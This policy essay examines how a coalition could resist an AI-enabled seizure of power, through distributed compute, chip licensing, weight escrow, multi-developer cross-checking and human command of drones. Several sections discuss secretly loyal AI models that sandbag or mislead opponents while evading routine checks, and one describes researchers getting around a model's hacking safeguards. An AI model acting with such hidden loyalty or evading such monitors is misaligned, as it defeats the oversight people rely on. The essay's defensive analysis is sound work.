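Spreading data centres across democratic countries, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends, would put some compute beyond the reach of the controller's soldiers and courts. This has to happen before a seizure, because nobody could build a frontier data centre in the weeks after one. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, adds that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a region that already owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. This deterrent would plausibly work on a government that wants to keep trading, but a controller fighting for survival might accept the losses. The project also supports its claim with a scenario rather than a historical case.

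Several countries can share compute and still leave one person in charge of it. In Qureshi's interview with Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, Hadshar worries about international bodies that would bring all AI development into a single institution. She prefers something like Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, with a governing body that gives contracts to several competing developers. The same distinction applies to data centres. If one director can reassign every chip in a five-country project, having five sites protects against a local power cut but does little to stop the director from misusing the chips.

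Public compute is vulnerable because whoever seizes the state also gains control of its computers. CNAS urges Congress to spend much more on the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to compute, because rising chip prices may otherwise shut them out. This is a good reason to fund it, but a president who controlled the agencies running the programme could quickly close the coalition's accounts. Public compute would be more useful for reversing a power grab if universities, provinces, courts and the legislature held the machines and passwords themselves. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have frontier AI, and wider access to compute generally, so that the most powerful group does not get too far ahead of everyone else.

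Companies often own the chips used in national AI programmes. What the industry calls "sovereign AI" made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but companies own most of those chips. Knowing that a data centre belongs to a national programme therefore tells us little about who could be ordered to switch it off.

Another proposal is to keep chips, clouds and models under separate owners, so that a plotter who controlled a model company would still need a cloud company's consent to run its models. OpenAI and Anthropic already depend on cloud companies in this way. Google does not, since it designs chips, owns data centres and builds models. The separation is also weakening elsewhere. Anthropic plans to buy its own chips, and SpaceX now rents some of its compute to Anthropic and Google. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX are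 both among the ten largest cloud providers for the first time.

Separate ownership helps only if each layer has several suppliers. With one chip company, one cloud provider and one model developer, the coalition needs all three to cooperate, so a controller who commands the police can cut it off by coercing any one of them. With four independent cloud providers, the speaker could move to another when the first closed his account, provided his software ran on both. Estmark could test this in an ordinary year by making a ministry switch cloud providers within a week.

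### Guarantees built into the chips

None of these measures affects the compute the controller already holds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism that might, called a FlexHEG. It would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles everything going in or out. This processor could prove facts about the chip's work, such as how much compute went into training a model, without revealing the user's data. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking large jobs unless the user has an unexpired licence. The power to set those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

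Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply this to rival countries. In the simplest version of a mutual veto, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding operating licences. They do not expect states to use the veto regularly, but the threat would give lagging countries some leverage to make leading ones slow down or share their technology. They also suggest a domestic use. If AI runs most of a country's military, whoever controls that AI controls the country, so guarantees in the hardware might protect the lawful chain of command.

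Licensing could help a restoring coalition stop the president's tax agents without storming a data centre. If Estmark's neighbours stopped approving licences for her chips, the agents would halt when the current licences ran out. But the same mechanism could also stop the speaker's agents, depending on how many approvals a licence needs. Suppose Estmark and its two neighbours had signed such an agreement before the seizure, and the president now holds Estmark's approval key.

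| Approvals each licence needs | What the president can do alone | What changes if one neighbour sides with her |
|---|---|---|
| All three governments | She stops both neighbours' chips, and either of them can stop hers | Little, because the remaining neighbour and the president can still stop everyone |
| Any two governments | She cannot stop the neighbours' chips, and hers stop unless one of them approves | The two allies keep their own chips running and stop the third country's |
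| Only the chip's own government | She keeps her chips running and stops the coalition's chips inside Estmark | Her ally can also stop chips that the coalition uses on its territory |

Under the first rule, the veto that was supposed to restrain the president lets her stop the speaker's model, which runs in a neighbour's data centre, by refusing to sign. A shutdown on all sides might even suit her if she had kept older chips without the mechanism or stockpiled long licences before she acted. The rule requiring two approvals works much better, as long as both neighbours stay loyal to the agreement. They could also agree to transfer Estmark's key to parliament after an unlawful seizure, but somebody would have to decide what counts as unlawful, and two hostile neighbours could use that power to disable an elected government.

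Timing gives the president another advantage. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might need a firmware update every three months to keep working. If licences followed the same schedule, a president who seized power the day after a renewal would have three months to consolidate before her chips stopped working. A shorter interval would restrain her sooner, but it would also let anyone who captured the approval process cut off the coalition within days. Petrie and colleagues would let the interval change with circumstances, so anyone trying to seize power would also have a reason to take control of that setting.

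The physical protections also favour whoever holds the keys. Petrie and colleagues keep the self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can use it as a remote kill switch, but an expired licence would have much the same effect, more slowly. If the speaker's soldiers captured one of the president's data centres, they could not unlock the chips just by opening the enclosures, because tampering would erase the secret keys and might destroy the chips.

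A coalition would also have to trust hardware that somebody else made. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could hide flaws in the licence mechanism and later use them to restrict the other's chips. They consider pairing two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if they disagree. That would make a hidden backdoor harder to exploit, but either bloc might then lock the device by making its own processor disagree. If factory inspectors thoroughly examined one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

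One possible safeguard is a guaranteed minimum of computing power. Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the rules that chips could follow. If this rule covered small groups of chips, the speaker's pension service would keep running even if every licence lapsed. The president could try to exploit the exemption by splitting her AI workforce across thousands of small groups, since running models does not require one big cluster. The rule would therefore probably have to limit how many exempt groups one owner could have.

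Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the mechanism is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. The mutual veto seems to be the riskiest part of the design for reversing a power grab. It would be safer to let states veto very large new training runs than to let them veto the use of every chip, including those in a pension office. A controller would then struggle to extend her lead, and she could not use her vote to stop services the coalition depends on.

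### Would a large lead make the rest useless?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that minority compute is worthless. Aarne and Petrie describe how AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into an exponentially growing one, which those behind could not practically close while the growth continued. Under the ratio formula, if efficiency improved ninefold a year, a ratio of 16 to 1 would become 144 to 1 once the coalition fell a full year behind, and almost 1,300 to 1 once it fell two years behind. A controller that far ahead might have her agents break into the coalition's data centres rather than try to outcompete them.

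Hadshar argues that a billionaire who wants more human workers has to find suitable people, persuade them and manage them, whereas someone with money and chips can copy an AI worker almost at once. The controller would be able to spend wealth on AI labour that earns more wealth.

But instead of catching up, the coalition only has to keep a lawful government working until enough of the controller's suppliers, soldiers and foreign partners abandon her. Much of that work takes a fixed amount of compute. The controller would also need time to turn her lead into physical power. She may have better algorithms in weeks, but chip factories take years to build, and she would need robots or people to occupy a port.

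Owners of computing power changing sides can shift the balance faster than the coalition catching up on research. In the 80-to-5 example, closing the four-month lag would reduce the effective ratio from 23 to 16. If the owners of the uncommitted 15% joined the coalition instead, it would have 20% of the world's compute, and the ratio would fall to about 6 to 1 even with the lag. If a cloud company holding a quarter of the controller's compute then also joined, the controller would have 60% and the coalition 40%, or about 2 to 1 after adjusting for the lag. Independent owners are therefore valuable even if they start the crisis neutral, and a controller would have good reason to go after them early.

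This reply is strongest in the first weeks, when the controller's lead is only months and many owners are waiting to see who wins. It weakens if the lead grows to years, or if her agents can enter any connected network they choose. More chips would then help the speaker little, and his staff would do better to keep the pension records on machines with no network connection and carry the payment lists to the bank by hand.

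## Who needs AI models that the controller cannot withdraw?

A coalition with its own chips still needs a model to run on them, and the model's supplier may be able to withdraw it. In Estmark this matters most to the people the president wants to stop: the speaker's staff, the judges who review her decrees, the auditors who examine captured AI systems, and the engineers and bankers who keep services going without her. They could get a model in four ways.

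Most customers send requests over the internet to a model that runs on computers the developer controls. Some use a copy that a cloud company or the customer runs under a contract with the developer. A developer could also place its weights in escrow with a custodian, who must hand them over after an agreed event, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it.

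| Form of access | Who can end it | What the coalition keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | The developer, or a government that can give the developer orders | Nothing it can run |
| Hosted copy | The developer, the host, or a government that can give either of them orders | Perhaps the chips, but no model |
| Weights in escrow | The custodian, or a court with power over the custodian, until the handover | The weights, if the handover came first |
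| Downloaded open weights | Only someone who seizes or disables the machines that hold them | Every copy on other machines, as old as the day of the download |

Hosted copies often depend on the developer more than they appear to. Anthropic sells one of its strongest models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic hosts the fast version that Microsoft's customers use, while Google's customers can choose between a version managed by Google and one managed by Anthropic. A ministry that bought the model from Microsoft to avoid depending on Anthropic might therefore still depend on it. Contracts also offer limited protection. Google Cloud promises not to retire an earlier version, Fable 5, before 8 June 2027, but that promise cannot stop a government from ordering the model shut off sooner.

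### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

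At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. He also threatened civil and criminal penalties, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models on.

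Anthropic responded the same day with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It objected that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them, and that the same standard would halt almost every new release. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this case.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could then serve a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but that Fable 5 stayed off. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, while the company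 was still working to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models and quick warnings about ways around its safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

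Lutnick did all this with an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence. There was no new law, published rule or court order. His authority is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so calling this an export of the company's technology is a stretch. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), the official who runs export controls told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

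The government had a security reason, negotiated with the company and lifted the controls after 18 days, so this was not a power grab. But a controller in Washington could send the same kind of letter, and it would work fast. A suspension that long would have outlasted both the Berlin coup of 1920 and the Moscow coup of 1991, and the lawsuit came only on the eleventh day.

Such a controller could cut off opponents without naming them. Lutnick's order covered only foreigners, but any American judge, legislator or newspaper that used the two models also lost them, because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. The staged return could also help a controller, since whoever decides which organisations are trusted can restore service to allies first.

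Estmark's president cannot give orders to the speaker's American supplier, but the speaker's staff could still lose their model over a dispute that has nothing to do with Estmark, because they are all foreign nationals under US export law. A second American supplier would protect them if the first one failed, but not if the US government restricted both. On 26 June another developer also limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown. At least one of the speaker's models should therefore come from another country or run on his own machines.

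The June case is good evidence of how fast a government can withdraw a model, but not of how much harm a withdrawal would do. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. A court or pension office that had relied on one model for two years might find switching much harder.

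### Weights in escrow

Escrow would let a developer keep its weights secret in normal times while giving a coalition a claim on them in a crisis. Its reliability depends largely on the custodian. If a single notary in Estmark's capital holds the weights, the president can seize them by sending someone to the notary's office.

One remedy is to encrypt the weights, store copies in many places, and split the key among *n* custodians so that any *k* of them can unlock the weights together. Anyone who wants to block a release must then capture *n* − *k* + 1 custodians. Suppose Estmark's five custodians are its supreme court, its central bank, a university, and a court in each of the two neighbouring countries. If any three can unlock the weights, a president who captures the three in Estmark can stop the neighbours from unlocking them. Lowering the threshold to two would let the neighbours act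 without Estmark, but it would also let a thief who breaks into any two of the five take the weights.

The custodians also need to know when to release the weights. A contract could name an event that is easy to check, such as a week without service. But under that rule they would have released Fable 5's weights on 19 June 2026, during a dispute that ended eleven days later, and developers are unlikely to accept such a rule. A vote by the last elected parliament, wherever its members can meet, would be a better trigger, although a president could claim that a rival parliament is the real one.

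Export law might also get in the way. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone a model's weights, unlike answering their prompts, probably counts as releasing technology. An American developer might therefore need a licence to deposit its weights with a custodian abroad. Estmark would have to arrange the deposit well before any crisis, replace it whenever a new version came out, and have someone practise starting the model on local machines.

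### How far behind are the models anyone can keep?

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. US export rules also exempt software already in wide circulation, so the government would have trouble licensing a model that sits on thousands of disks. But the developer cannot repair those copies, and criminals and hostile states can download them too.

The best open models are good enough to be useful. Chinese labs have released systems, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, that rival leading American models on benchmarks, according to Fortune (2026). The strongest closed models still score higher overall, and public benchmarks don't cover models that developers keep private. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies that automate their own research to have reasons to release less, so some of the most advanced systems might never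 be released. A controller who captured such a company would have a larger lead over open models than public benchmarks suggest.

In a small comparison prompted by the June dispute, Anthropic checked whether other models could find the security flaws in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, found the same ones as Fable 5. Anthropic also tried the single exploit on eight other models, including Kimi K2.7, and all eight could reproduce it. But the flaws were easy, and Anthropic had a reason to show that Fable 5 had done nothing special. A gap probably remains at the top of the range, since Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

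An open model could therefore probably handle the routine part of the speaker's defence, which is reading his own software and repairing ordinary flaws. It would defend poorly against the president's agents if they were running something like Mythos 5.

Filters on closed models can also hinder this work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many security requests that are probably harmless, and it sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. An engineer trying to repair a substation's control software in the second week after a seizure might get only the older model's help, while a controller who had captured the developer could turn the filters off.

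### Where people store open weights

Many developers share open models through Hugging Face, a website that holds more than 3 million of them and has 18 million users, according to Nvidia. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, Fortune (2026) reports. A year before the announcement, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor.

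Nvidia promises to keep the site open to every model builder and says nobody will need its chips to use it. Techzine notes that several observers had doubted the site could stay neutral under the dominant supplier of AI chips. Even if Nvidia keeps its promise, the purchase would give the company that makes most of the world's AI chips a main library of the models that run on them. A single government order to Nvidia could then interfere with both.

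The sale changes less than this might suggest. Hugging Face was already an American company that the US government could regulate, and people feared restrictions on open models before the deal. Nvidia cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. The risk is to people who assume the site will always be there and have not kept a copy.

Keeping such a model is cheap. A university, a provincial archive and a bank in Estmark could each download a few good models every year and store them on disks. They would also need to know, years later, that nobody had altered the files. Forethought suggests that developers compute a digital fingerprint of each model right after training and save it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the weights, and it changes if even one weight does. If the speaker's staff got a model from a university across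 the border, they could recalculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the archive. A match would prove that nobody had tampered with the model since its release, though not that the developer had built it honestly.

### Who should get the strongest capabilities?

Forethought proposes that capabilities too dangerous to publish be shared with a moderate number of trusted bodies that watch one another. It reasons that a dangerous capability creates a very high risk of a coup when only one actor holds it, and a risk from terrorists and foreign enemies when everyone does. Limited sharing should reduce the risk of a coup without giving everyone the capability. Locking it away from everybody is risky too, because anyone who got around the lock would be the only one who has it.

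| Capability | Who would receive it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and manufacturing | Very few people, under the oversight of both the executive and the legislature | Private companies may not do potentially coup-enabling work without government supervision |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First, those who protect AI developers, the armed forces and the bodies that oversee developers; later, many others | Several parties check that defenders repair the flaws they find and do not exploit them |
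| AI research | Employees from several teams, auditors and public AI safety institutes | No team or small group of executives gets much better models or much more compute |
| Strategy, persuasion and general office work | The public if possible; if not, company boards and staff, auditors, all political parties, foreign governments, journalists and academics | Recipients get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives |

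Where trusted bodies cannot have a capability themselves, Forethought would at least let them read the records of how others use it.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 resembles the rule for cyber capabilities, because the company gave defenders the model first. It also shows a weakness in how recipients are chosen. Anthropic picked the original partners, and in late June the government had to approve which organisations regained access. Parliaments and courts have no obvious place on a list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure.

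Forethought's scheme covers who should receive each capability but mostly leaves open whether anyone could take it away. Losing access matters less for cyber defence than for the other capabilities, since Estmark's grid engineers would keep the benefit of any repairs they made before the president cut them off. Strategic advice goes out of date quickly, so a party leader who lost access on the first day would soon be at a disadvantage. Auditors would be even worse off, because the president's developers would keep producing new models that nobody outside could examine.

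### Parliaments, courts, auditors and journalists

Forethought's list includes most of the institutions that check an executive. In Qureshi's interview, Hadshar argues that these institutions need frontier AI because checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. She expects information to pile up so fast that even a supreme court or an investigative journalist will need AI to decide what to read. In Estmark, the president's agents might draft 400 decrees in a week. A court with a dozen clerks and no AI would still be reading them when the president replaces the judges in the summer.

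How these institutions get access to a model matters as much as how good the model is. If Estmark's parliament bought AI through the president's procurement office, the president could cut off its access by letting the contract lapse. Parliament would be safer with its own budget, contracts with suppliers in more than one country, and a few machines outside the capital that can run an open model.

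Confidentiality is another reason to run a model on one's own machines. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it retain their data for 30 days so that it can study attempts at misuse. This is a sensible precaution against hackers, but it would leave a judge's draft ruling, or a reporter's notes on a source inside a ministry, on a company's computers for a month, where a government might demand them. Forethought's proposal to have several outsiders read usage logs has the same drawback for newsrooms. Reporters could use an open model on their own machines for anything that might identify a source, and a stronger online service for the rest.

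The auditors need AI close to the developer's own to find a well-hidden loyalty, so an open model on a local machine would not be enough. Forethought wants developers to show them the model's internals and training data, and ideally the code that produced both and its change history. A developer under the president's orders would stop cooperating at once. But the auditors would still have the fingerprints of every model they had approved. If the president replaced the tax office's model with one that obeyed her, anyone who could copy the new files would see that they did not match the approved model's fingerprint.

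Stix and colleagues propose that before companies use AI systems internally, they tell selected outsiders, including government agencies, what those systems can do. This could expose an AI company executive who was secretly gathering power. It would help much less against a head of government, who might run the agencies that receive the information. Forethought also proposes informing legislators from every major party, some of whom would have a strong motive to speak up.

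### Why a thousand copies count as one

Suppose the tax office runs 10,000 copies of a model and parliament uses 50 more copies to check their work. If the developer secretly made the model loyal to the president, all 10,050 copies share that loyalty, and the checkers may approve whatever helps her. Forethought notes that secretly loyal systems could deliberately perform badly for everyone except the person they serve, and could give that person's opponents misleading advice. To outsiders, this would look like an ordinary mistake.

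Models from different developers offer better protection than copies of one model, as long as their faults are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that any one model has a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to the president. The chance that three models are all compromised is still 5% if they are copies of one model, but about one in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) if they were built independently. Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a cause that affects all three models, such as a common supplier of training data. The chance that all three are compromised rises to slightly over 2%, about 160 times the independent figure. Adding a fourth or fifth model would then hardly help, and the coalition would do better to look for the common cause.

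Forethought suggests that systems from several developers could monitor one another in high-stakes work. For a change to Estmark's pension software, the procedure might run as follows:

1. A model from one developer writes the change.
2. Models from two other developers review it separately, without seeing each other's verdicts. At least one of them runs on the coalition's own machines.
3. An ordinary test program, with no AI in it, applies the change to a few thousand old files for which the correct payment is already on record.
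4. If the reviewers disagree or a payment comes out wrong, an engineer reads the code and decides.

The coalition should probably let the engineer overrule a reviewer. If every model had to approve, a single disloyal one could stop pension payments by objecting to everything. Honest models will also disagree often, so the engineers could spend most of their time on false alarms and start approving changes without checking them. Thousands of routine checks may also miss a loyalty that takes effect only in rare circumstances, such as when a file names one of the president's relatives.

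Cross-checking also needs models of roughly similar ability. Forethought points out that if one project is far ahead, nobody else's systems can judge its work. The project's own audits would not be a substitute, because the AI systems doing them might share the loyalty they were meant to detect. This is one of Forethought's arguments against merging AI development into a single national project.

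Even competing developers may be less independent than they look. Some developers use distillation, which means sending another company's model a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review mentions that Anthropic has accused foreign labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. An open model distilled from a closed one could inherit some of its blind spots, such as a tendency to overlook a certain kind of security flaw. It is less clear whether it would also inherit a secret loyalty. A loyalty that rarely affects the closed model's answers might never appear in the copied ones, but somebody who expected the copying could try to make it appear there.

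When choosing a second model, Estmark's speaker may therefore learn more from its training history than from the name of the company that sells it. Older models could be useful for the same reason. A model that an archive downloaded before the president had any influence over AI developers is unlikely to be loyal to her, though it may be worse at programming. The speaker's staff could have a newer model write each repair and an old one check it, though the old one will miss some problems.

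## Which armed forces must stay under human officers?

Suppose a president's drones have surrounded parliament. Reliable AI models would let the speaker audit software and pay pensions, but the drones would still be there. Coalitions resisting a power grab have seldom been strong enough to drive such a force away. They have mostly relied on its members to stop obeying orders, which drones loyal only to the president would not do.

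An officer who refuses an order takes one unit away from the controller, who may still find another. An officer who delays runs less personal risk, because he can blame a missing form or a blocked road, and the controller may not realise he is stalling until it is too late to send someone else. A unit that defects also brings its weapons to the coalition and leaves every other commander wondering which units will defect next.

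### How much defection matters

The best-known figures on defection come from the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compiled 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in which large numbers of people tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or secede. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they report that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Their 2008 article of the same name reports that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if the security forces defected. They counted only large, systematic breakdowns in obedience as defections, which excludes lone deserters like those in Myanmar.

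The 46 is presumably a ratio of odds, since a probability above about 2% cannot rise 46-fold. If a campaign without defections had a 30% chance of success, multiplying its odds by 46 would raise that to about 95%.

Even so, the figure is probably far too high as an estimate of defection's effect. Soldiers tend to change sides once they expect a campaign to win, so some of these campaigns would have won without defections. A typical nonviolent campaign also lasted about three years, by which time Estmark's president would have replaced every officer she distrusted. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth found in 2020 that fewer than 34% had succeeded in the decade after 2010.

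### Seoul, 3 and 4 December 2024

In South Korea, delay was enough to defeat martial law. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared it on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and a military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so Yoon had to prevent the 300 members from casting 151 votes against it.

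Police closed the gates, and members climbed over the walls. Special forces were coming by helicopter, but officers at the Capital Defense Command, which controls the airspace over central Seoul, delayed their clearance by about 40 minutes. The first helicopters landed shortly before midnight. Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building around 12:30 a.m. Parliamentary staff had piled furniture in the corridors, and they sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

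Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak said he did not carry out the order, and Yoon denied giving it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had received a similar order from his commander and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got into the building voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30.

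Officers facing prosecution have good reason to stress how little they did, but South Korea's Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, also credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Hardly anyone openly turned against the president. The Assembly needed two and a half hours, and the delay by the airspace officers accounted for more than a quarter of that time. Drones that took orders directly from Yoon's office would not have waited for clearance or stopped at the bridge.

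### Why part of an army can be enough

A controller needs to hold only a few places for a short time, provided the rest of the army stays out. In Gabon in February 1964, about 150 soldiers and gendarmes arrested President Léon M'ba at night without resistance. French paratroopers reinstated him about two days later. Gabon's army was tiny, but the same applies to larger armies.

Suppose Estmark's army once had 30,000 soldiers, and machines have replaced 10,000 of them. If the president needs 500 machines at each of eight places to seize power, such as parliament, the main broadcaster and the gates of the nearest barracks, that is 4,000 machines, or 13% of the army. The 20,000 human soldiers can stop her only if somebody orders them to advance on machines that will certainly fire if ordered to, and each commander will first want to know whether the others will join.

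Partial automation therefore helps the president in two ways. Her 4,000 machines act without hesitation, and the human units stay in barracks because they have doubts. For this reason, safety depends more on whether some human-led force can reach the capital within about a day, and whether its commander has lawful orders to do so, than on the total number of human soldiers.

### Approving strikes and commanding units

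Public debate about military AI is mostly about whether a person must approve each strike. Requiring approval protects civilians in war but would do little to stop a seizure of power, which can happen without any strikes. The soldiers in Seoul shot nobody, and Estmark's drones took control of parliament by surrounding it.

Commanding a unit involves much more than approving its strikes. The commander decides whether the machines leave their depot, where they go, what they guard and whose orders they accept. An officer with that authority could have kept Estmark's drones in their hangars. An operator who only approves strikes sees a target on a screen, perhaps hours after the machines have blocked the streets. The president could also give that job to one of her aides.

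Officers in the middle of the hierarchy may disappear for ordinary military reasons. A guest in a podcast interview by Rodriguez expects drone swarms to change command more than any other aspect of war, because they can coordinate faster and on a larger scale than people. Today's armies pass orders down through battalions, companies, platoons and squads. A general who could direct a swarm himself would save time by skipping these layers, but he would also bypass people who could refuse his orders. Business Today reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that one leader might command 10 million autonomous drones.

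American policy mostly addresses the use of force. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new kinds of autonomous weapon must also go through a review by senior officials, which the deputy secretary can waive in an urgent military need, but the directive does not ban them. *AI Enabled Decisions* (E-International Relations, 2022) notes that the drafters of an earlier version deliberately left the wording flexible. It adds that software can shape a decision long before anyone approves it, through what it shows the people deciding.

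A president could satisfy that directive while her own staff commanded every drone in the capital. The checks around it also seem to be weakening. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide testing of major weapons, and thinks the present administration may further loosen the AI rules it inherited.

### Splitting machines among junior officers

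Forethought proposes several ways to prevent any one person from commanding enough machines for a coup. The first would keep the existing chain of command and put junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so a general could move a large force only through human subordinates.

Suppose a hundred officers each command 100 of Estmark's 10,000 machines, and each officer has a 20% chance of being willing to join a coup. The president can expect 20 willing officers, who command 2,000 machines, half of what she needs. But if she needed only 2,000 machines, her chance of having enough willing officers would be slightly better than even.

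She would also have to find them. If half of the honest officers she approached reported her, each approach would carry a 40% risk of exposure, and she would have less than a 1% chance of making ten approaches without being reported. Plotters who rely on human armies have always faced this risk. An army of obedient machines removes it, because a plotter doesn't have to find out which machines are willing to join.

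Splitting command works only if the machines obey their own officers. If the president's office can send a software update to all 10,000 at once, the hundred officers have no real control. The officers would need to hold the codes for their own machines, and preferably also the keys to the hangars and ammunition stores.

### Joint approval of large operations

Forethought's alternative is to let a large group of machines act together, but only after several people approve its orders. Bigger changes to its objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful changes.

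Suppose five officers hold the approval keys, any three can authorise an operation, and each officer independently has a 20% chance of being complicit in a coup. The order goes through if three, four or all five are complicit:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The coup order would pass about 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% if one officer decided alone. A higher threshold lowers that risk but makes it easier for complicit officers to block a lawful order, such as one to defend parliament.

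| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance a coup order passes | Chance complicit officers can block a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

The calculation assumes that the officers are independent of one another. If the president appoints all five, she can choose people who owe her their careers. Suppose there is a 15% chance that she has packed the whole panel with accomplices, and that otherwise the original figures hold. The risk rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.058, or about 20%, which is no better than the risk with one honestly chosen officer.

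Splitting the appointments helps, but a president with two accomplices on the panel still has a 49% chance of getting the one other approval she needs from the remaining three officers. With one accomplice, her chance of getting enough approvals is 18%. Parliament, the courts and the armed forces should therefore choose at least four of the five officers.

The panel also needs protection from dismissal. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused and left, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor. If each replacement has a 20% chance of agreeing, a president who can try ten has an 89% chance of finding one who will. Estmark could bar anyone from replacing a key holder during an emergency, and have the machines reject a new holder's key for the first month. The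 machines would also need secure communications to recognise forged approvals.

### A ban on domestic use

Forethought more tentatively suggests a simpler rule that would forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens. The machines could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only human soldiers would deal with a domestic uprising. Ordinary people could understand the rule, and a soldier who saw an armed robot outside parliament would know that someone had probably broken it.

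The exceptions are hard to write safely. Estmark's president has already blamed a foreign cyberattack for her defeat, so she could call the speaker's supporters foreign agents. The exception for AI systems would let lawful machines fight the president's machines, but it would also let hers attack the coalition's drones. The ban would also have to cover deployment as well as firing, because machines can block a door without firing.

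In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act generally stops the federal army from enforcing domestic law, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use troops at home in several loosely defined situations. A ban on domestic use of military AI with the same exceptions would leave the president to decide when it applied. Forethought wants independent teams to test military AI in a very wide range of scenarios before deployment, because a rule such as "no domestic use" could fail in unusual cases.

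### Switches that do not depend on the AI's judgment

Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have remote off-switches controlled by humans. These would be hard-coded, so that they work even if the AI has learned the wrong lesson from its training or has a secret loyalty. CNAS (2026) supports this reasoning, warning that nobody can reliably predict how large neural networks will react across varied situations, especially amid the deception and rapid change of war.

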